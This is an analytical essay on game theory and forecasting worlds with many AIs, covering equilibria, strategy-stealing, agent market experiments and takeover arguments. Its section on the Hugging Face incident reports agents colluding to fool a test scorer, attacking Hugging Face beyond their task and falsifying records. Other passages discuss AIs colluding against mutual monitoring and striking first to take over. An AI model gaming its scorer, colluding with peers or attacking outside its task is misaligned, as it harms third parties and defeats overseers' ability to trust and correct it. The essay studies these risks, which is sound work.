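The **folk theorem** generalises this. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit her to. In this example, the companies might earn barely more than in a price war, almost the full profit of a cartel, or nearly anything in between.

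Kang's proof applies to both the harbours and the freight rates, but it shows only that play will approach some equilibrium. In Leike and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the agents likewise end up either cooperating or defecting for ever, and a forecaster who knows only that both are rational can't predict which.

### Learning that never settles

Agents that adjust to each other may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed this in 2002 for rock-paper-scissors, where four numbers completely describe both players' strategies. The strategies of two simple learners move in regular loops if a tie scores zero, but can become chaotic if a tie gives one player points and takes the same number from the other. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) quotes their conclusion that extrapolating chaotic behaviour is difficult "even for intelligent humans".

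Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, a study that a journal published in 2013, asked how common this is. They generated two-player games with 50 moves for each player and random payoffs. Each player gave every move a score and used higher-scoring moves more often:

probability of a move = e^(β × its score) / (the sum of e^(β × score) over all moves)

new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the move would earn against the opponent's current mix

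The number β sets how strongly players favour the better moves. With β at 1, a player choosing between two moves that score 2 and 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. The number α sets how fast players forget, so a small α means a long memory.

The strategies usually settled when one player's gains were nearly the other's losses and memories were short, but they usually kept changing, often chaotically, when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Describing the two strategies takes 98 numbers. In the most complex case shown, one move had long periods when its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² and short bursts when it was very likely. A forecaster who studied the record during a quiet period would have had no reason to expect that move. The payoffs also went through calm periods and sudden bursts, rather like share prices, so they would have been hard to forecast too.

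Sanders and colleagues extended the model to more players. With two players in pure conflict, chaos appears only as memory becomes perfect, but with three or more it appears over a range of memory lengths. In one simulation with three players and 20 moves each, the probability of a given move varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. As the number of players grows, the range of settings in which strategies reliably settle on a single result shrinks to nothing. Chaos becomes more common if the players' interests are opposed, and multiple possible resting points become more common if their interests are shared, as in the harbour game.

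The result for large numbers of players comes from an approximate calculation for games with very many moves. Simulations quickly become too big, since a game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion random payoffs. Real games have more structure than random ones, which may make them easier or harder to learn.

A more serious question is whether highly capable agents would learn like this, since these players never consider how their opponents think. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even when each player has only two moves, but it leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would behave the same way.

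Galla and Farmer argue that if a few numbers are enough to describe the chaos, a careful observer can look for similar moments in the past and see what happened next. With dozens of numbers, close matches are so rare that no realistic record would contain enough of them. They conjecture that some games are "inherently unlearnable" by any method that relies on past play. If they are right, more intelligence wouldn't help much, but they haven't proved it. Their argument also doesn't apply to an agent that knows its opponent's goals or has a copy of the opponent's program.

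### What an observer can still forecast

Foster and Young stress that their theorem limits what the players can predict about each other. An outsider may still predict averages. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other will show heads as often as in the past, and play the best reply to that. Their forecasts of the next round stay poor, but over time the share of heads approaches its equilibrium value.

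In the example with snacks, Alice will show heads in about 62.5% of rounds, a rate that Bob's preferences determine. If she shows heads more often than that, he switches to tails, which gives her a reason to show tails as well. An outsider who knew how much Bob valued the snacks could therefore forecast how often Alice shows heads better than Alice could forecast Bob's next move.

An outsider can also put a bound on either player's lead when the prize is always a dollar. A player who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds in the long run, whatever the opponent does. If both players are capable enough to notice when they are losing and switch to tossing coins, neither will stay far ahead. This forecast becomes more reliable as the players become more capable, provided they stay evenly matched.

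**Reading each other's code.** Agents that can inspect each other's programs don't have to rely on past moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Suppose the two freight companies compete for a single week, and both submit a program that charges the high rate if the other program is identical and the low rate otherwise. Both then charge the high rate, and neither gains by submitting a different program. Each company can also see in advance what the other will do.

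This arrangement is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code makes the two differ. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a sturdier one, in which each program charges the high rate if it can prove that the other will. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, which stood in the way of an agent trying to trust its successor, resolves this circularity. If a proof existed that both charge the high rate, both programs would find it and charge that rate. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists. The programs can be written quite differently, as long as each has time to find the proof.

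Two programs that predict each other by running the other's code instead of reading it can get stuck in an endless loop, since each would simulate the other simulating it. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that a little randomness prevents this. If each program cooperates without simulating the other 5% of the time, and otherwise copies what the other does in a simulation, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

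Prediction can still be difficult when agents can read each other's code. Tennenholtz also proved a kind of folk theorem for such programs, which shows that a wide range of results is possible even in a game played once. The agents may know exactly what will happen after reading each other's programs, but an outsider who hasn't seen them still can't say which equilibrium they will reach. In matching pennies, programs that never choose at random have the same problem as the person typing predictions into Ismael's box. If the programs can toss coins, each can read the other's probabilities but can't predict the result of the toss.

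A binding commitment can make the harbour game easy to predict. If one planner signs an irrevocable contract to use South Harbour, the other planner's best reply is South. The contract works only if the other planner learns of it before choosing. If the planners prefer different harbours and each commits to its own preference at the same moment, their ships will not meet.

Both methods work only if the rival can check them. A company could show its rival one program and run another, and a contract doesn't bind anyone if its owner can quietly cancel it. Even if an honest owner hands over every number in a neural network, nobody can yet read those numbers as they would read a ten-line program for setting freight rates.

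## What does this do to forecasts of a world with many AIs, or one for every person?

In a **many-AI scenario**, several powerful AIs act with different goals or owners. In a **personal-AI scenario**, each person has a powerful AI that acts for them. A forecaster of either world faces the problem of the two shipping planners on a much larger scale. Rivals with private payoffs may never learn to predict each other, and agents that do settle down can reach any of many different equilibria.

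People still make confident forecasts about both scenarios. Two forecasters can agree about how capable the AIs will be and still expect opposite results, because one thinks attack is easier than defence and the other doesn't. To judge such a forecast, we have to find the premises it depends on and ask how well anyone can estimate them.

### Hopeful forecasts

OpenAI wrote in its founding announcement in December 2015 that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as widely and evenly distributed as possible. Co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

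Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar forecast in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He wants each person to have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasts this with a central system that automates all valuable work while people live on a share of its output.

A simple calculation supports the idea that several AIs are safer than one. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of having goals that suit people. If there is only one, people have a 10% chance of a good result. If there are ten, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one has such goals is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. People could then support that one against the others, much as a small state can tip the balance between two alliances.

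But the same calculation makes it almost certain that at least one of the ten has harmful goals. More AIs therefore help only if a good one can protect people more easily than a bad one can harm them. The ten chances also may not be independent. If all developers use similar training methods, the ten AIs may all turn out well or all badly, and the chance of a good result falls back to 10%. The AIs might also make a deal that leaves people out, as the leading systems do in one ending of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

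Some people also hope that personal AIs will make bargains that people now find too much trouble. Suppose a thousand residents would each pay $5 a month to stop a harbour from unloading ships at night, and the harbour company would agree for $3,000 a month. Everyone could gain, because the residents would pay up to $5,000 in total, but nobody wants to spend the time negotiating with a thousand neighbours. Personal AIs could find the deal, agree on the terms and collect the money in seconds.

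Easy communication doesn't fully solve the problem. Each resident's AI can save its owner $5 by claiming that she doesn't mind the noise. If more than 400 of them do this, the offers fall below $3,000 and the ships keep unloading. More capable AIs might also be better at bluffing. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no trading rule can generally guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Their theorem already assumes perfectly rational traders, so greater intelligence alone can't remove this limit.

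### Worried forecasts

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that developers succeed in making AIs that do as they are told, and still expects a disaster. He writes about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means a system that can match people in most kinds of thinking. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first AGIs follow the orders of the people who control them.
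2. Nobody uses an early AGI to stop everyone else from building one, because the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war.
3. More and more groups acquire AGIs, which soon become able to improve themselves.
4. Someone orders an AGI to hide, improve itself in secret and attack before anyone else does. The first to try this probably wins.

Herd compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided the worst result of a similar standoff, but there are only nine of them. After readers discussed his argument, he came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop the others despite the danger, contrary to step 2. He also thought people might survive for a time if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences, but he didn't expect that arrangement to last indefinitely without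 some new way of cooperating.

Step 4 needs the most support. Herd cites a fuller analysis by Eli Tyre, whose conclusion depends on two conditions. The decisive weapons must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop them cheaply or quietly. If rivals could anticipate and counter a weapon, striking first would be much less appealing.

Michael Nielsen, the physicist who objected to Vinge's word "unknowable" in 1998, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the basic danger is how much power a superintelligence gives its owner or itself. Even a perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage in the hands of a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire weapons of mass killing in the 1980s and 1990s.

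Nielsen uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a set of simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group with ordinary resources cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks someone will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He presents this as an opinion, without a detailed argument. He points out that the order of inventions matters, since a missile shield does far more good if it exists before many countries have long-range missiles.

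Nielsen suspects that people's answers depend on their training. Physicists and chemists have learned how much can stay hidden in the physical world, while economists have had less reason to think about it. This may explain why the two groups often disagree about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show which group is right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control step by step, even if nobody attacked them and no AI ever disobeyed its owner. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives people some influence over both. If AIs take over most of these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Each replacement may save money, and a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't.

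Lewis Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which groups of AIs can go wrong in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate by agents with the same aim, as when the shipping planners want to exchange cargo but send their ships to different harbours. **Conflict** comes from opposed aims, as when the planners start a price war that ruins both companies. **Collusion** is unwanted cooperation, as when the planners keep freight rates high at the customers' expense. Collusion matters most for the hope that AIs will check one another, because colluding AIs would help one another do what they were meant to prevent.

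### What each forecast needs to be true

| Forecast | Premises it relies on most |
|---|---|
| AIs check one another | Defence is no harder than attack, and the AIs don't collude |
| Each person's AI extends that person's will | Each AI serves its owner, and nobody's AI is far stronger than everyone else's |
| Cheap bargaining leaves people better off | The AIs keep their bargains, or someone can make them |
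| AGI spreads and an owner strikes first | Attack is easier than defence |
| People gradually lose influence | People have influence mainly because others need their work, and AIs can do that work |

After bombing the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying in 1984, the IRA warned her government that the bombers had to be lucky only once, while the government had to be lucky always. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeds. But attackers may also need to be lucky many times. If an attack takes 20 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, they have a 64% chance of noticing the attack before it ends.

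These figures favour opposite sides, and which one to use depends on whether a single success is decisive and whether defenders can respond once they notice something. Security staff can estimate both for break-ins at a particular company, but nobody can do so for weapons that haven't been invented. Herd argues that an AGI could avoid detection by building its factories underground or far from Earth, which would remove the defenders' advantage in the second calculation.

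Inequality between AIs is much easier to measure, because researchers can have different models negotiate or compete, then compare the results. They can also compare how much computing power each owner has. To forecast these differences, they have to guess future prices and whether developers will sell their best models to everyone.

It is harder to tell whether an AI serves its user. A company typically builds and runs a personal AI, and may profit when the AI recommends one product over another. Auditors can check ordinary use for recommendations that favour the company, but the results are much weaker evidence of how the AI will act when conditions change or when it recognises a test.

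Courts and payment systems already enforce small commercial bargains, and we can learn from their records how often people break them. No court, however, can force a government with a superintelligence to keep its word. In theory, AIs could reassure each other by showing their code, but nobody can yet read a neural network well enough for this to work.

So a forecaster can put rough numbers on inequality and on everyday contracts, and can partly measure loyalty. She has the least evidence about attack and defence, where hopeful and worried forecasts of war disagree most.

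### Would people with aligned AIs keep their share?

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources through AIs that serve them, and an AI with harmful goals controls the other 1%. The main argument that people would keep about 99% of the influence over the future rests on an assumption that Paul Christiano named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for every strategy the harmful AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

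The name comes from games such as Hex, in which players take turns placing pieces and an extra piece never hurts. The mathematician John Nash showed in the late 1940s that the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a piece anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

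The version about AI uses symmetry in a similar way. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had worked out the argument that Christiano's assumption was meant to support:

1. Divide the people's 99% among 99 groups, each with as many resources as the harmful AI.
2. Each group's AI does whatever the harmful AI would do to gain influence.
3. All 100 competitors are now in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total.
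4. The 99 groups together can therefore expect 99%.

This outcome can be forecast without forecasting actions, because nobody has to know what the best strategy is. Instrumental convergence makes the forecast more plausible, because an AI that serves people could copy a harmful AI's methods of getting resources without copying its goals. People would gain what Christiano calls "flexible influence", such as money or computing power, and decide later how to use it.

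In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that defers to its owner might go along with her mistakes, while an AI with harmful goals would not have that handicap. Dai saw a tension between keeping an AI under its owner's control and making it competitive over the long term.

Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to choose the strategy. By following her short-term preferences, he meant obeying an order more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company, because car companies are profitable". The AI would decide which resources to collect, using everything that a harmful AI would know about their value. This reply answers the objection only if the AI can correctly judge what its owner would want after careful thought. She may have no way to check, since she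 may not be able to understand the strategy.

Most of Christiano's essay is about ways the assumption can fail. The table lists the main ones and adds some examples.

| Exception | How people could lose influence |
|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | People's AIs are less capable, or don't really serve them |
| Some goals are easier to serve | Making as many paper clips as possible is easier to specify than a good life |
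| People are fragile | A harmful AI can survive a pandemic that would kill the people its rivals protect |
| People can change their minds | A harmful AI persuades an owner to want something else, so it doesn't need to defeat her AI |
| Some agents threaten others or take reckless risks | People give way because they have more to lose |
| People want other things too | People spend resources on the present that a harmful AI would invest |

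The last exception weakens the forecast without overturning it. If the harmful AI invests all of its 1% in gaining influence, and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the amounts are 1 and 9.9. The harmful AI then gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%, and people still have most of it. But if the harmful AI kept investing everything, it could gain more in later rounds.

Recklessness can do more damage. Suppose two equally strong AIs compete for control of the future, and each has a 50% chance of winning if neither takes a large risk. Either can instead take a gamble that has a 70% chance of giving it control and a 30% chance of destroying everything. If one of the AIs is reckless and cares only about winning, it will prefer the 70% chance and gamble if it gets the opportunity.

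The cautious AI serves people who value their own control at 10, the rival's control at 8 and destruction at 0. If they wait, the rival gambles and they expect 0.7 × 8, or 5.6. If they gamble first, they expect 0.7 × 10, or 7. If they surrender at once, they get 8, so surrendering is better for them than copying the reckless strategy. The symmetry fails because the two sides care differently about what happens if both lose.

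Even when each side keeps its share, the total can shrink. Suppose two AIs each own land worth 50 and compete for new land worth 100, which is divided in proportion to what each spends on the contest. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and gets half the new land, so each ends up with 75. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, each would have had 100. With ten AIs that each start with 10, each spends 9 and ends up with 11 instead of 20. The forecast about shares is right in both cases, but the competition uses up much of the value. An enforceable agreement would prevent this, so the strategy-stealing argument also needs the premise about bargains.

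It also doesn't imply equality. If everyone's AI competes equally well, someone who starts with a thousandth of the average wealth can expect to end with about a thousandth of the average influence. Kulveit and colleagues' worry still applies to people who own little and live on their wages, because they can't invest their share of the labour market once employers stop paying for labour. Christiano adds that some people may mistakenly think it a good idea to hand their resources to an AI that doesn't serve them.

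He wrote that he adopted the assumption for the sake of argument, and he saw making it true as a research goal. That seems the right way to use it. The assumption lets a forecaster start from equal shares and then ask how large each exception is, but it doesn't show on its own that people with aligned AIs would be safe.

### A billion personal AIs

In the personal-AI scenario, very small differences in reliability can change the forecast completely. Suppose a billion AIs each have the same yearly chance *p* of causing a worldwide disaster, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

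P = 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000,000

which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−1,000,000,000 × p).

| Yearly chance for each AI | Chance of a disaster within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10% | about 63% |
| 10⁻⁸ | more than 99.9% | almost certain |

All three numbers in the first column look like zero to anyone who watches a single AI, and testing can't separate them either. If a billion AIs run for a year without a disaster, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3 in a billion. At that upper limit, the chance of a disaster in the next year would be 95%. Lowering the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 30 such years.

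The same formula shows why Herd might expect humanity to survive a handful of superintelligences for a while but not indefinitely. If five governments each have a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5% in a year and 39% over a century.

The example treats the AIs as independent. Most people would probably use copies of a few models, so one bad update could affect hundreds of millions of AIs on the same day. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this year's update is flawed and raises *p* to 10⁻⁸, and that *p* is otherwise 10⁻¹². The average value of *p* is about 10⁻¹⁰, which would give a 10% chance of disaster if the AIs were independent. The real chance is only about 1.1%, because almost all the danger comes from the unlikely case of a flawed update. If that happens, many AIs fail at once, possibly including the defenders' AIs.

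A shared flaw can therefore lower the chance that any disaster happens while making the worst one larger. It also makes a record of safe years less informative, because every update in those years may have been a good one.

Other connections change *p* itself. If someone publishes a recipe for ruin, the danger from every AI rises at once. If no such recipe exists, a lone AI may have no way to cause a worldwide disaster. A billion AIs could also include hundreds of millions that watch for trouble, as Altman hoped, in which case *p* might fall as the number of AIs grows. Or one AI that misbehaves might draw in others. We therefore can't multiply the risk from one AI by a billion to find out whether having more AIs raises or lowers the overall risk.

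### How do today's agents trade with each other?

Researchers have begun to test groups of AI agents in small markets. When a result comes from a mistake that loses an agent money, it is a poor guide to far more capable agents, which would probably stop making the mistake. Results that come from the rules or from someone's bargaining position are a better guide, since even a perfect reasoner would have to deal with those.

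Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of result in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which some agents shop for invented customers and others sell for invented businesses. If a customer wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, her agent searches for candidates, asks about the parking, compares offers and pays.

The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a seller than a good product.

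The preference for first offers is a mistake, and a more capable shopper should learn to wait for a second offer. The dependence on search may last longer, because even a superintelligent shopper can't buy from a business it has never heard of. Whoever runs the search tool would have influence over every buyer who relies on it. But a capable agent might look for sellers in other ways, if the market allows it.

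*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents built on language models with a theoretical bargainer that reasons perfectly about the other side's private information. The language models reached a deal in 98.9% of talks over supply contracts, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the theoretical bargainer. With the cost of delay included, the models obtained 66.2% of the possible value and the theoretical bargainer 96.4%.

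These agents almost always reached agreement but fell far short of the value they could have gained, so the rate of agreement alone overstates how well they bargain. More capable agents could close most of that gap by agreeing sooner. This gives some support to the hope that agents will be able to bargain with little time and effort, at least in markets where a court will enforce the contract.

Market rules can also reduce the need for clever bargaining. Under a *strategy-proof* rule, no participant can gain by lying about what they want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with several rules for matching participants. Under strategy-proof rules, the LLM agents came closer to the results the designers intended. Some descriptions of the rules may have been too complicated for the models, and different models reasoned differently in the same market.

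A strategy-proof rule should work at least as well with more capable agents, because even a perfect reasoner can't gain by lying under it. But the proof covers only choices within the market. An agent could still bribe the person who runs the market, or collude with other agents if the rule protects only against individual lies. Real markets would also have many more agents, who meet repeatedly and whose preferences change.

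In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), larger models got better deals within Google's Gemini series, but not consistently across all the models in the study. The number of sellers had a more reliable effect. Buyers' agents did worse with every model when there was only one seller. A superintelligent buyer might still have to pay a monopolist a high price unless it could find a substitute.

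In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long online market, similar to classified advertisements, in which its Claude models bought and sold real goods for employees in its San Francisco office. One aim was to see whether stronger models would gain an advantage.

According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item than those with the weaker one, Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal, which was about $22. The people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice they were doing worse.

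This was a small test among colleagues who had little at stake, and the figures come from a news site's summary. The lack of complaints is still worrying for the personal-AI forecast. Competition might protect owners who know that their AI gets bad deals, because they can switch to another, but it can't help owners who don't notice. The experiment also doesn't show whether the gap between two future superintelligences would be larger or smaller than the gap between Opus and Haiku.

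Outside such controlled tests, it can be hard to know whether the participants are AIs. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) describes Moltbook, an internet forum that opened in January 2026 and supposedly allowed only AI agents to post. Many of the conversations were authentic, but some of the participants were people pretending to be AIs, so a forecaster who used the forum to study how AIs interact would have been partly studying human behavior.

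### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of a large group of agents acting together began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, and had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. Some of the agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and others soon joined in.

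In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the records. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

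Most of the agents' shared work went into fooling the program that scored their tests. The attack grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly a way to learn how the scoring worked. One agent acted as an organiser and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

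Rahwan and Cebrian's argument about interacting agents implies that a forecaster who tested one agent at a time would have missed this. She would also have made a large error by assuming that each agent's chance of joining the attack was independent of the others'. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack (at least 480) quickly joined it. If she had given each agent an independent 1% chance of joining, she would have expected about five to join.

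The incident is evidence against the simplest version of the hope that AIs will check one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Using many copies of a system to monitor one another therefore gives little protection unless someone has tested whether they would report each other.

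It is weaker evidence about AIs that belong to rivals. All these agents came from one company, faced the same scoring program and could gain from the same trick, so they had few reasons to oppose one another. Agents serving two competing shipping companies would have more. The 1,200 were also only those, out of tens of thousands, that had found the message board, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how an average agent would behave.

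Greater capability might make collusion more or less likely. Cooperating served the agents' own aims, because together they achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone. More capable agents with similar aims would have at least as much reason to work together. But developers could train later models to refuse such invitations, or isolate them properly. One incident shows that large-scale collusion between supposedly separate agents can happen, but not how often it would happen among superintelligences.

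Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as writing that, compared with incidents six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her alarm deserves attention because she had read the records closely, but nobody has a way to measure how close an incident is to takeover.

The evidence may become harder to collect. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Even so, they falsified small things in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong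 reason to expect sabotage from the model this time but doesn't expect to be able to say the same of future models.

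## How confident may a forecast about superintelligence be?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone can measure whether attack will be easier than defence. People who agree that nobody can foresee the outcome still disagree about what to conclude.

### Is uncertainty a reason to relax?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the unpredictability of AI should make people less alarmed. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, which included the scientific revolution and, in part, the wars of religion. He thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", or treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely.

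Cowen also suggests why people who think about AI for a long time become gloomy. Anyone can describe the end of the world in a sentence, but a good future has many parts that must fit together, so bad futures are easier to imagine, whatever their probability. This is his best point, because he identifies a bias in how people come up with scenarios.

Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that Cowen had moved from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine". Suppose astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejected three candidates:

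- No major invention has killed humanity so far, so this one probably won't. But one could instead count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, and conclude that replacement is almost certain.
- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1%. But anyone could lower that figure by thinking of more outcomes.
- Nobody has proved that AI will kill us. But nobody has proved that it won't, and a lack of studies isn't evidence of safety.

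The best defence of Cowen is that his conclusion is mainly about choices. He thinks the calm of recent decades will end with or without AI, so nobody can choose to preserve it, and we should ask whether we will get something in return for the upheaval. This is a fair answer to people who compare AI with boarding an unsafe plane, since it denies that we can stay off the plane. But governments can still influence how fast AI develops. Cowen's belief that the benefits will outweigh the harm is also a forecast, and his agnosticism should weaken it as much as it weakens forecasts of doom. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* argued that radical uncertainty should moderate both optimism and pessimism.

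### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

Alexander was wrong to write that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose a superintelligence might kill everyone, rule over them or leave them alone. Under this rule, a forecaster who knows nothing would have to give each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%.

She could instead give each outcome a probability of one third. But if she then splits "leaves them alone" into "stays on Earth" and "departs for space", and gives all four outcomes equal shares, the probability of extinction falls to a quarter, even though she has learned nothing new. Alexander objected to this method when someone lists a hundred outcomes, but his 50% comes from doing the same with two.

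The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a ship has 100 miles to sail at a speed somewhere between 10 and 20 miles an hour, so the voyage will take between 5 and 10 hours. A forecaster who knows nothing more could treat all times in that range as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance that the voyage takes less than 7.5 hours. If she instead treats all speeds as equally likely, the chance is 67%.

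A probability of extinction therefore has to come from some reason for dividing up the possibilities one way rather than another. Alexander, who claims to have such reasons, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% after long thought, and complained that Cowen would commit only to "a distant possibility".

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody's reasons for a probability of AI catastrophe are good enough to inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability: similar cases, theory and judgement. Insurers use records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory,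 so they have to rely on judgement.

Those judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, and paid them to persuade one another over several months. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | A quarter of the group were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
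|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Trusting whoever has the better record is a poor way to settle the matter when the events are rare, as Narayanan and Kapoor show. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect her flaw from their Brier scores.

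That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a true chance below 1%. But nobody has even 1,000 settled questions about possible catastrophes, so the objection still holds. It matters because the difference between two small probabilities can have large consequences, as in the example of a billion personal AIs.

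A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, since everyone can see who consistently predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to publish forecasts for the next few years, but it doesn't help much with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave a better reply. They claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the danger, but they have no more past cases to support this than their opponents have for their own claim. They also discuss only reasons why estimates of the danger might be too high, because they think anyone who wants the state to limit people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but we can't use it to tell which policy is safer.

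They advise choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A year later, *AI as Normal Technology* developed this advice into a case for resilience, which means making society better able to absorb whatever goes wrong. The reader's question of whether such policies should also have to work if the risk is high seems fair.

### Six premises

Many forecasts of disaster rest on a chain of premises, such as that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it wins. To find the probability of the conclusion, multiply the probabilities of the premises, each given that the earlier ones are true. With six premises, the results are:

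| Probability of each premise | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 |

Someone who finds every step very likely and someone who finds every step a bit more likely than not therefore differ almost sixteenfold about the conclusion. This explains how Yudkowsky and Soares can regard the outcome as an easy call while others who take the argument seriously give it a probability of a few per cent. In an estimate published in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability between 40% and 95%, which came to about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his figure to above 10%.

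Multiplying probabilities can also give an answer that is much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A single miss proves little, but Silver kept the chance at 50% for the later stages, even though a candidate who survives the first three has shown strengths that should raise his chances in the next three.

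The chain above gives a probability of 0.26 for one path to disaster. If a second, independent path to the same outcome is equally likely, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.74², or about 45%. A critic can make one path look improbable by splitting it into ever smaller steps, but each split also leaves out the ways events could skip that step.

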